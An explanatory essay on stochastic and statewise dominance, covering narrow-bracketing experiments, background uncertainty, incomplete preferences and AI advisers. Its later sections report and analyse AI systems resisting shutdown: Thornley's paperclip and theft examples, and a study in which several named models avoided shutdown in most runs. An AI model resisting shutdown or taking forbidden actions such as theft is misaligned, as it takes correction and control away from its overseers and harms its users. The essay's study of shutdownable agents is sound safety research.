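When the money was hypothetical, 73 per cent of participants chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and 60 per cent did when small sums of real money were at stake. Each choice looks reasonable alone, since many people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss, but the pair looks less reasonable when the payoffs are added together.

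| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The less popular pair has the same odds and pays $10 more in each column, so it stochastically dominates the popular one. But it doesn't do better in every state, because the two gambles depend on separate draws. If the risky gain fails and the risky loss doesn't occur, which has a 3 in 16 chance, a person gains $240 with the popular pair and loses $750 with the other. The argument against the popular pair therefore relies on Stochasticism, the assumption that only the odds of each total matter.

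Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a London laboratory. The small stakes were a hundredth of the amounts above, in pounds.

| Version | Participants | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small real stakes | 53 | 28% |
| Small hypothetical stakes | 44 | 34% |
| Large hypothetical stakes | 48 | 54% |
| Small real stakes, with the four possible totals listed | 45 | 0% |

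In a survey of the American public with large hypothetical stakes, 66 per cent chose the dominated pair when they saw two separate decisions, but only 6 per cent did when they saw the totals. So almost all respondents followed dominance when the totals were added up for them.

One of the survey's other problems doesn't fit this explanation. Even with the totals listed, 29 per cent preferred an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing to an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this result. They also found no significant effect of education or mathematical skill on the rate of dominated choices. Adding up two decisions is easy, but people have to think of doing it. Education did seem to help people with Birnbaum's hidden-dominance problems.

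### Why almost any attitude to risk can lead to this

The example seems to depend on people being cautious about gains and bold about losses, but Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that much less is needed. Suppose a woman would accept £40 in place of a coin toss for £100 or nothing, so she would give up £10 of the average payment to avoid the risk. With larger sums she is less cautious, and for a toss between £1,000 and £1,100 she would accept nothing below £1,048, which is only £2 less than the average. Someone offers her both of these choices:

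1. £41 for certain, or the toss for £100 or nothing. She takes the £41.
2. £1,047 for certain, or the toss between £1,000 and £1,100. She takes the toss.

Together, her choices give her an even chance of £1,041 or £1,141, while the opposite choices would give her an even chance of £1,047 or £1,147.

The same construction works for anyone who brackets narrowly, except people with *constant absolute risk aversion*, who would give up the same amount to avoid a gamble whether or not a fixed sum is added to all its prizes. So a woman whose separate choices all fit expected utility can still choose a dominated pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that a person who brackets only partly, giving almost all the weight to her total and a little to each separate result, will still violate dominance in some pair of choices unless her absolute risk aversion is constant.

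Constant risk aversion protects her only if the gambles are independent. Suppose she values a 50% chance of £100 at less than £45. She can take either £45 or a gamble that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and either another £45 or a gamble that pays £100 if the same toss lands tails. She takes £45 both times and gets £90, although the two gambles together would have paid her £100 whichever way the coin landed. Bruno de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem, as Rabin and Weizsäcker restate it, implies that anyone who brackets narrowly and isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of correlated choices like these.

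A person can also bracket partially by considering her salary and bonus together but her investments separately. Ke and Zhang analyse a model in which she groups her sources of income, evaluates the risks within each group jointly, and combines the results. They find that larger groups make stochastic dominance easier to satisfy. Smaller groups can strengthen her preference for getting a given distribution of total income from a single source, even though only the total affects how much she can spend.

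### How background uncertainty creates dominance

In these examples, the wide view rules out a pair of choices that seemed harmless. It can also settle a single choice that dominance leaves open. Suppose someone offers the market trader a coin toss that will win her £200 or lose her £100. The toss is worth £50 on average, but if she considers it alone, neither accepting nor refusing dominates.

Her other income this year is also uncertain. Suppose it is most likely to be close to its usual level, and each further £100 above or below that level is 10 per cent less likely than the last. The coin toss is independent of her other income. Her chances of reaching various totals are then as follows.

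| Total income for the year | Refuses the toss | Accepts the toss |
|---|---|---|
| At least £1,000 below usual | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| At least the usual level | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| At least £200 above usual | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| At least £1,000 above usual | 17.4% | 18.6% |

Accepting gives her a better chance of reaching every level, including those not listed, so it stochastically dominates refusing. For any target, the toss can help her only if her other income leaves her up to £200 short, and it can hurt her only if she would otherwise reach the target with less than £100 to spare. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range in which the toss helps is twice as wide. Accepting therefore raises her chance of reaching the target unless her other income is much more likely to be just above it than just below. With this shape of distribution, accepting would stop dominating refusing only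 if each further £100 were at least 38 per cent less likely than the last.

This affects even Rhoda, Buchak's cautious agent. Considered alone, the toss is worth −£25 to her, so she refuses it. But her formula respects stochastic dominance, so she must accept the toss if her income is like the trader's and she applies the formula to her whole income.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020) show in *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise* that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, some independent background risk is strong enough to make the first stochastically dominate the second. Their theorem doesn't imply that any actual person faces such a risk.

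The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that many people do, and he builds a theory of choice on that claim. He proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. Without other risks, this rule is very lax and would let a rescuer prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand. With enough background uncertainty, the rule becomes nearly as strict as maximising expected value.

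The theory requires background uncertainty with four features:

- It must be independent of which option the agent chooses and of how that option turns out.
- Its value must add to the value of the option's result.
- Its probability density β must have tails that thin out no faster than an exponential curve. Formally, the ratio |β′(x)|/β(x) must stay below some fixed number for every x.
- It must be spread widely compared with what is at stake in the choice.

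Tarsney proves a sufficient condition that combines the last two. An option's advantage is the sum of the differences between its chance of reaching each level and the other option's, over the levels where its chance is higher. Its disadvantage is the corresponding sum over the levels where its chance is lower. The option dominates if its advantage divided by its disadvantage is greater than the largest ratio between background densities at any two points no further apart than the range of the stakes. For the trader's toss, the advantage is ½ × 200 = 100 and the disadvantage is ½ × 100 = 50, so the ratio is 2. Her stakes span £300, and the density of her other income never changes by a factor of more than about 1.37 over that distance, so the toss dominates. If her other income were more spread out, that factor would be closer to 1, and gambles with a lower ratio of advantage to disadvantage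 would dominate too.

### Long shots

Tarsney prefers this theory to expected value mainly because of how it treats tiny chances of enormous benefits. He considers an agent who cares about the total number of lives saved and is 95 per cent sure that the background total is within 500 lives of its central value. An action has a 50 per cent chance of losing one life and a chance p of a benefit.

| Possible benefit | Higher expected value than doing nothing | Stochastically dominates doing nothing |
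|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | p above 25% | p above about 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | p above 0.025% | p above about 0.3% |

For the ordinary gamble, the two standards almost agree. For the long shot, dominance demands a probability about twelve times as high.

A larger prize can't always make up for a smaller probability. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a gamble with probability p of saving an astronomical number. For any target, saving the one life is enough to reach it if the background total would have fallen less than one life short. The gamble can't raise the chance of reaching the target by more than p, however large the prize. So the gamble dominates only if p is greater than the probability that the background total falls in the most likely one-life interval.

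If uncertainty about the total value in the universe covers about a billion lives, that threshold is about one in a billion. Dominance may then require an agent to take a gamble whose chance of success is somewhat higher than that, but it lets her decline one whose chance is 10⁻³⁰. An agent who maximised expected value would have to accept even the second gamble if the prize were large enough.

### Is our uncertainty the right shape?

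The condition on the tails is easy to violate. Suppose the trader's other income follows an ordinary bell curve with the same standard deviation as before, about £1,340. The toss then improves her chance of reaching every income level except those more than roughly £8,650 below usual. The chance of her income falling that low is less than one in ten billion, but the dominance condition must hold at every level, however unlikely, so accepting no longer dominates.

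A limit on her losses has the same effect. If her other income can't fall more than £5,000 below usual, she could end the year £5,100 below usual if she accepts the toss, but not if she refuses. Most people's losses have some such limit. A cautious agent like Rhoda might still accept in both cases, because the toss does so well at every other level, but dominance alone would no longer require her to.

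Tarsney gives three arguments that thick tails are appropriate, at least for an agent who cares about the total value in the universe. First, thin tails would require her to become ever more confident, as the totals grow, that one total is likelier than a nearly identical one, and she has no evidence for that confidence. Second, the total depends on the number of galaxies, which has no known upper limit, and a plausible prior from cosmology gives that number very thick tails. Third, if she is unsure which distribution is right, the average of the candidates has tails as thick as the thickest among them.

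The third argument is powerful, because the toss dominates again if the trader is 99 per cent confident in the bell curve and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the original distribution. But the result is also delicate, because whether dominance requires her to accept an everyday bet depends on how she spreads a tiny probability over incomes she will almost certainly never have. Someone who already thinks the toss is a good bet will welcome the extra argument, but someone who doubts it could reasonably ask why these remote possibilities should determine whether to accept it.

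A further difficulty is that if the universe is infinite, adding a few lives may not change the total. Tarsney leaves this largely unresolved, but points out that infinite totals cause at least as much trouble for expected value.

### Should distant risks affect a local choice?

It seems odd that a doctor's decision about a risky operation should depend on how many sentient beings live in other galaxies. Tarsney tries to make this seem less odd with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be. He must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable.

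If Methuselah also has a box that will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, with an even chance that the number is within 10,000 of zero, the gamble now stochastically dominates the safe option. He can no longer defend the safe option by saying that it guarantees him 100 happy years, because the box might take them away. The gamble gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 happy years, or at least any other total.

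The story is convincing because all the years belong to Methuselah. Tarsney extends it to utilitarians, for whom a distant stranger's happy years count as much as anyone else's. He also extends it to anyone who gives total welfare some weight alongside other considerations, because uncertainty about the total is usually large enough to swamp those considerations.

A doctor could resist the extension by denying that she is trying to bring about a high total. She may want this patient to live and think that happy strangers elsewhere couldn't compensate for his death. If so, the background isn't part of her outcomes, and the original choice remains open. The extension applies only if she cares about the total, and dominance doesn't determine whether she should.

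Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, supports the wide view by appealing to an agent's own other decisions. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value throughout a large series of decisions, and that each choice should be guided by the series it belongs to. For example, if the trader accepted a hundred independent tosses, she would gain £5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. This argument is easier to accept than one that appeals to distant galaxies, because the other decisions are hers. However, accepting the tosses still doesn't dominate declining them, since she could lose all hundred. The argument is also weaker for someone who will face only one or two decisions on that scale.

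### When other risks weaken a dominance argument

Adding the same independent risk to two lotteries can make one stochastically dominate the other, but it can't remove dominance that already exists. A correlated risk can. Suppose a dry day and a storm are equally likely, and a trader will take £300 on a dry day and £100 in a storm. She can have a free ticket that pays £110 if it is dry or one that pays £100 if there is a storm. The first ticket dominates the second on its own, but not once her takings are included, because in a storm it leaves her with £100 instead of £200.

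| | Dry | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-day ticket alone | £110 | £0 |
| Storm ticket alone | £0 | £100 |
| Takings plus dry-day ticket | £410 | £100 |
| Takings plus storm ticket | £300 | £200 |

The dry-day ticket stochastically dominates the storm ticket if she considers the tickets alone, but not if she includes her takings. She may sensibly choose the storm ticket because it pays when she needs the money. People buy insurance for the same reason. Statewise dominance is still safe to follow, because adding the same takings to both options in a given state can't change which is better.

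The trader who chooses the storm ticket has applied dominance to the totals she cares about, and neither total dominates the other, so her choice isn't a counterexample. In all these cases, other risks either correct the scope of the principle or let it rank more options. Secondary satisfactions pose a greater challenge, because including them can overturn even a statewise dominance ranking, as the patient's dread did.

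### Feeling each risk separately

The wide view can count people's feelings about particular risks as a loss that comes with an option, although it may seem to ask people to ignore those feelings. Suppose waiting for the coin toss would bother the trader as much as losing a fixed sum. With her original distribution of other income, accepting still dominates if that sum is £20. It stops dominating when the sum exceeds about £38, although accepting would remain worthwhile on average until the sum reached £50.

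How much the toss bothers her may depend on whether she thinks of it separately from her other income. That income already has a standard deviation of about £1,342, and adding the toss raises the standard deviation of her total income to about £1,351. She will hardly notice the difference if she worries about her total, but if she worries about each risk separately, she may lose sleep over the toss as well as the others.

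Feelings like these might justify the popular pair in Tversky and Kahneman's problem. A person could find a sure loss so painful, and the hope of escaping one so comforting, that the difference is worth more than $10 to her. If the outcomes were described in full, the pair she prefers would not be dominated. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a related defence based on a later theory by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people experience gains and losses as good and bad news about what they will be able to buy. Someone with such feelings may reasonably treat risks separately if the results arrive at different times. But in the experiment the results arrived together, and Rabin and Weizsäcker conclude that the separate choices were errors.

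Their participants' behaviour supports this. If a feeling about the sure loss had been worth the extra money, some people should have kept the dominated pair when they saw the totals, but in the laboratory nobody did. The test is imperfect because people who see only the totals can't see the sure loss. A better test would show the separate decisions and the totals together, and ask people who still chose the dominated pair what they gained from it.

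The patient's dread is harder to relieve by taking a wider view. He may also be unsure about his savings or his daughter's exams, but those uncertainties won't make it easier to wait for blindness or the loss of his balance. They also won't remove the dominance argument against his treatment. If those other outcomes are independent of his illness and their value simply adds to the value of his health, refusing treatment still dominates when only final results are compared. He can accept the wide view and still choose the treatment, provided that the total includes what the wait would be like.

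## Whether an AI agent should keep dominance for weighty decisions

Anyone who applies dominance to the patient's choice needs to know what the wait would be like for him. The patient can imagine it, but an AI system advising him has to find out.

How much this matters depends on whose preferences the system acts on. Some AI agents may act on their own preferences, which can be just stable patterns in what they choose. Others choose for people or advise them, and then those people's hopes, fears and plans count whether or not the system has any, just as a dentist who has never feared needles can make allowances for a patient who does.

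An agent that acts on its own preferences may feel no dread, but not knowing an outcome makes planning harder for any agent. If a warehouse agent won't learn until June whether a shipment is coming, it has to keep shelves empty until then. If its table of outcomes leaves out the empty shelves, it may choose the wrong supplier by following dominance.

Pope and Selten wrote about human decision makers, so applying their objection to AI is an inference they did not make. The inference seems safest for AI advisers, whose clients are people. The academics in Pope's survey who chose a dominated act were also choosing for others.

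### What the rule offers a designer

Statewise dominance can be applied without specifying exactly how much a client values every outcome, which nobody can do. A designer who knows only that a client prefers more money to less can still have the system reject an investment that pays less than another in every state.

Stochastic dominance is almost as undemanding. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) cites a 1969 result that someone who maximises expected utility obeys it if and only if she prefers the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one. A correct dominance verdict therefore holds for every client who maximises expected utility and has that preference, however cautious she is.

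Other people can also check dominance verdicts. If an agent rejects an option after comparing it with another in 1,000 scenarios, an auditor can refute a claim of statewise dominance by finding one scenario in which the rejected option does better. Expected-utility calculations are harder to audit because a small change in a probability can reverse the verdict. However, an auditor who checks only the numbers won't notice a missing consequence.

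A further argument is that violations may be exploitable, as money pumps suggest. Some writers on AI go much further and predict that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, because any other pattern of choice would let someone exploit them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, disputes this. Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three claims that would let us predict AI behaviour in this way:

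- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

Bales argues that all three are false. If he is right about the first, designers can't assume that advanced systems will come to obey dominance on their own. They would have to build the rule in or train systems to follow it.

They still have a reason to want it. Software can repeat an offer thousands of times an hour, so a trading agent that gives up £1 for nothing may keep doing so until someone notices. But a test for exploitation that tracks only money would also flag an agent that pays for early news it can use, as the translator did.

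### A dominating plan that costs a family its house

A couple with two children have money in a fund that will pay out in September. Their AI adviser can hold it in two ways. Plan A pays for an independent valuation, so the family learn in March how much they will receive. Plan B skips the valuation and gets them £2,000 more, but they don't learn the amount until September.

| | Fund does well | Fund does badly |
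|---|---|---|
| Plan A, news in March | £90,000 | £70,000 |
| Plan B, news in September | £92,000 | £72,000 |

Plan B dominates, so the adviser picks it. But the couple want to buy a house near the children's grandmother. The seller needs a commitment by the end of April, and the bank won't lend until it knows the size of their deposit. They could buy the house under plan A however the fund performed, but under plan B they lose a house worth £6,000 more to them than anything they could find in the autumn.

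| | Fund does well | Fund does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with the house | £96,000 | £76,000 |
| Plan B, without the house | £92,000 | £72,000 |

Plan A now dominates. The adviser applied the rule correctly but recommended the wrong plan because it didn't know about the house. Expected utility would have led to the same mistake, since it also favours plan B on the first table, whatever the odds.

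Once the agent knows, it can also look for other options. Suppose an insurer will guarantee the deposit for a fee, so that the family can buy the house under plan B. They would have £98,000 or £78,000, minus the fee. Plan B with the guarantee dominates plan A if the fee is below £2,000, and plan A dominates if the fee is higher than that.

The couple could easily have mentioned the house, but a client who hears that plan B pays more whatever happens has little reason to bring it up. Pope's focusing bias could therefore affect what the client tells the adviser as well as the calculation. An adviser that asks about the family's plans before making a recommendation is more likely to hear about the house.

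### When an agent cannot rank every outcome

Suppose the adviser asks, but the couple can't put a price on the house. They may prefer neither "the house and £90,000" nor "no house and £110,000", and adding £500 to either option wouldn't change that. Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*. If the couple were indifferent instead, any small improvement to one option would make them prefer it.

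When preferences are incomplete, rules that all look like dominance can disagree. Suppose the couple can't rank a house near the grandmother against a flat near work. A housing scheme tosses a coin to decide which of two waiting lists gets the house and which gets the flat, and it pays £500 to anyone on the first list.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First list | House and £500 | Flat and £500 |
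| Second list | Flat | House |

The first list isn't better in either column, because £500 is too little to settle the comparison. Under a rule that Tarsney and colleagues call Statewise Negative Dominance, the first list therefore can't be better overall. But both lists offer an even chance of each home, and the first adds £500, so it stochastically dominates the second. Tarsney and colleagues count this conflict against the statewise rule. An adviser should probably do the same, since a family that chose the second list would give up £500 without improving its chance of getting either home.

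A weaker rule, *Negative Dominance*, is consistent with this case. Under this rule, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The house with £500 is better than the house alone, so the rule allows the first list to be better.

Negative Dominance has its own difficulty, which Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) illustrates with a collector called Mira. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the "Hard Game", a coin toss decides which of these trades she makes. Since she prefers neither trade to what she has, Negative Dominance implies that she shouldn't prefer the game to what she has.

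The independence axiom implies that Mira should. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk.

1. A coin toss to gain or lose four matchsticks is exactly as good to her as what she has. So is a toss to gain or lose four marbles.
2. By independence, a four-sided die that gives each of those four results an equal chance is also exactly as good as what she has.
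3. Now improve the die. When she loses four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks. She must prefer this die to what she has.
4. On two faces of the improved die she gains four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four. Because she is neutral about risk, these two faces together are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The other two faces are as good as the opposite trade.
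5. By independence, the improved die is therefore as good as the Hard Game, so she must prefer the game.

Lederman gives a series of formal results of this kind in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) and takes them as a reason to explore a decision theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

*Share the Sugar* finds a similar conflict when a choice affects several people. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would still be incomparable if the artist's life were slightly better. An AI system must choose between two lotteries for Carla and Dev.

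| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Carla an artist, Dev a banker | Carla a banker, Dev an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, slightly better off | Both bankers |

Lottery 2 gives each of them better prospects, because each has the same chance of either career and would be slightly better off as an artist than in lottery 1. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of lottery 1, because someone's career differs in every comparison. So Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that what is better for each person is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues treat this mainly as an argument against incomparability. They think people who accept incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, the rule Lederman looks for a way to keep in his own papers.

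A designer can build a system that follows both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance without contradiction. But if the system serves many people whose lives it can't fully rank, following both may require it to reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. This seems a serious drawback for a public service, and stochastic dominance seems the safer of the two to keep.

Incomplete preferences bring back the worry about exploitation. An agent might swap the house and £500 for the flat, since it prefers neither, and then swap the flat for the house alone, ending up £500 poorer. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies in this way. Sami Petersen denies this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which presents theorems about such agents. In the housing case, at least, the agent can avoid the loss by remembering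 what it gave up and refusing any later trade that would leave it with something worse.

### Timestep dominance

An agent that could achieve more by running longer has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes after the same length of time in both. Such an agent may care a great deal about how much it achieves in an hour, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two.

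The rule that matters for dominance is one he originally called *timestep dominance*. One option timestep-dominates another if two conditions hold:

- For every time at which shutdown might come, the first option has at least as high an expected utility as the second, given shutdown at that time.
- For at least one such time, it has a higher one.

Shutdown must have some chance of happening at the same times under both options. An agent that follows the rule never chooses the timestep-dominated option. Thornley now calls a similar condition Neutrality.

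His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it will probably run for one timestep. If it resists, it uses up resources that would have made one paperclip, but it will probably run for two timesteps.

| | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

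Allowing shutdown makes an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips, and resisting makes 1.8, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. But allowing shutdown makes one more paperclip than resisting in each column, so it timestep-dominates resisting.

Thornley defends the rule with the example of a free ice cream whose flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference about when shutdown comes won't give up a paperclip to change the odds.

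In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the agent's choice affects which column comes true, as it did for the student who decided not to study. Thornley replies that dominance reasoning then fails only for someone who prefers one column to the other. The student prefers passing to failing, but the agent doesn't prefer two timesteps to one.

This reply shows that the agent isn't irrational by its own standards, but it doesn't help the agent's users, who may care very much how long it works for them. Thorstad objects mainly to this loss to users, which he calls a safety tax. In his example, pressing a button gives an agent more time to collect coins, and an agent trained in Thornley's way chooses at random whether to press it. If it can collect one coin in the short time and 100 in the long time, it will average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent will collect 100.

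Thornley accepts a similar drawback in a case about money. An agent can work and earn $1 now, or steal $2 now. If it is still running at the next timestep, it earns another $100. The chance that it will still be running is 99 per cent if it works and 1 per cent if it steals.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% chance) | $101 (99% chance) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% chance) | $102 (1% chance) | $3 |

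Stealing timestep-dominates working, so the agent steals and costs its user $97 on average. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let itself be shut down by people, who can then retrain it to care about breaking the law. If the agent counted the theft as a $2 cost, working would timestep-dominate stealing.

Removing this recklessness altogether would also remove the safety. The same numbers could describe a second case, with "disable the off switch" in place of "work" and "leave the switch alone" in place of "steal". An agent that cares only about the money and its timing must choose the same row in both cases, so if it would work in the first, it would disable the switch in the second.

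An agent that follows the rule can still invest for later gains. Suppose one action earns $1 now and another earns $3 later. Neither timestep-dominates the other. Thornley proves that his conditions lead to a further rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for each shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. If shutdown can come either before or after the later payment, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

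Thornley also discusses cases in which the rule doesn't prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent might treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make ten paperclips in the second timestep instead of two. Resisting is then better in that timestep, so neither option timestep-dominates. Thornley replies that surviving after resisting only feebly would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist feebly and almost certainly fail.

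In another case, the agent will soon see a coin toss. On heads, it expects to run for three timesteps and make $2. On tails, it expects an early shutdown after making $2, but has a 20 per cent chance of a third timestep that would bring the total to $5. It can build a robot now that would raise this chance to 80 per cent. Given three timesteps, its expected earnings are

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5

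without the robot and

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33

with it. The earnings given an early shutdown are the same either way, so the agent builds the robot. Thornley points out that a robot costing $1 would not be worth building under Neutrality+. But on the same figures the agent would still build one that cost less than about 42 cents, so this defence depends on people keeping such precommitments expensive.

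Thornley acknowledges that agents of this kind violate independence, and Negative Dominance is one of the assumptions he uses to get from preferences about futures that are certain to preferences about lotteries. His proposal therefore keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence, which is the option Lederman explores. Someone who gives up Negative Dominance, as Tarsney and colleagues suggest, would need another argument for the step from certain futures to lotteries.

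A commenter on the forum post *The shutdown problem* asks whose beliefs decide whether one option timestep-dominates another. The agent's own beliefs may be incoherent, but if the standard is an idealised model of the environment, the agent will often be unsure whether one option dominates the other. The commenter also doubts that the trained preference would generalise reliably.

The evidence from training so far comes mostly from simple settings. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) set out a reward function for this training. Thorstad describes later work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who used that function to train agents that collect coins on a small grid. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split about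 0.47. The agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a different approach to shutdown. It models shutdown as a game in which a person sends the system her preferences and a message about whether she wants it to shut down. In this model, preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other.

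Whether the safety tax is justified depends partly on how much AI systems resist shutdown without special training. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the figure to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because continuing to solve maths problems harmed nobody. The study does suggest that clear instructions can achieve much of the rule's purpose, though not with every model.

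### How language models handle risk

An adviser like the family's would probably use a language model, and recent studies have measured how such models choose between gambles. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compares several with people in a betting task. All the models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely ones as less likely. Their attitudes to risk differed, with Gemini cautious, for instance, while Claude and DeepSeek strongly favoured it.

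Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared two models with survey data from several places, including Nanjing and Hong Kong. Both models were more cautious than the human participants, though OpenAI's o1-mini came closer to them than the other. The models predicted people's answers less accurately when prompted in Chinese than in English. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gives models and 100 people the same tasks, including one about an investment portfolio.

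These studies measure risk attitudes and don't test dominance. A cautious system and a bold one can both obey dominance, so we can't infer from the results how often a model would choose a dominated option. Distorted probabilities would lead to violations if a model weighted each prize separately, but not if it applied the weights in Quiggin's way. The effect of the prompt's language is more worrying, because translating a question shouldn't change the answer.

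One existing method could directly test whether a model respects dominance. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, over gambles with three possible prizes. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory matches the map. Each gamble is a point in a triangle. If the horizontal axis is the chance of the worst prize and the vertical axis is the chance of the best, moving up or to the left always produces a gamble that stochastically dominates the last one. A model violates dominance if its preference ever falls along such a path.

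A test for advisers should also check whether a model responds to the right information. Researchers could give it Birnbaum's two gambles with equal prizes combined, then the same gambles ticket by ticket, in both orders and in several languages, and check that its answer stays the same. They could then give it the family's two plans, first alone, then with a sentence about the house, then with a sentence about the family's dog. The answer should change for the house but not for the dog. A model that always picks plan B would lose this family its house but still get a perfect score on a simple test of dominance.

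### Three policies for an adviser

A designer could make dominance an *absolute rule*, so that the adviser always rejects an option that another dominates on its standard list of outcomes. The designer could instead make it a *filter*, so that the adviser first asks what the clients will feel and need to do before they get the news, adds the answers to the list, and only then removes dominated options. Dominance could also be a *default*, so that the adviser recommends the dominating option but the clients can overrule it.

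To compare the policies, suppose many families face the choice between plans A and B, and one in five has a house at stake. Plan B leaves those families £4,000 worse off and the rest £2,000 better off. The other assumptions are also invented:

- Asking about a family's plans costs £100 and reveals nine out of ten of the houses at stake.
- If the adviser wrongly recommends plan B, half of the families with a house at stake overrule it.
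- One in ten of the other families overrules it needlessly.

The table gives the average gain per family compared with putting everyone in plan A. In the last column, the families who lose out lose £40,000 instead of £4,000.

| Policy | Loss of £4,000 | Loss of £40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | £800 | −£6,400 |
| Filter | £1,420 | £700 |
| Default | £1,040 | −£2,560 |
| Filter, with the right to overrule | £1,300 | £940 |

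The absolute rule does worst in both columns because nothing corrects a bad description, and the adviser repeats the error with every family in the same position. The rule is still sensible when little is at stake, because asking every family about its plans would cost more than it saved if the loss were below about £560.

The filter fails when the adviser asks the wrong questions. It can also fail if the adviser accepts any concern a client mentions and so never recommends plan B. The adviser should therefore settle and record the description before it compares the plans.

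The default relies on clients noticing what the adviser missed. Many won't, and others will reject good advice because they misread the table, as most of Birnbaum's participants did. Letting clients overrule the filter therefore makes the average family slightly worse off when the possible loss is £4,000. It makes the average family better off once the loss exceeds £16,000, because correcting a rare, very costly error then matters more than preventing many small ones. For weighty decisions such as the patient's, a filter he can overrule looks best, provided he has time to think and the adviser tells him which consequences it considered.

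The people the adviser serves, not the system itself, should have the right to overrule dominance. This matters most for timestep dominance, which is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even when the agent's goals are wrong. If the agent could set the rule aside after considering more fully what it might achieve by running longer, it would again have a reason to resist.
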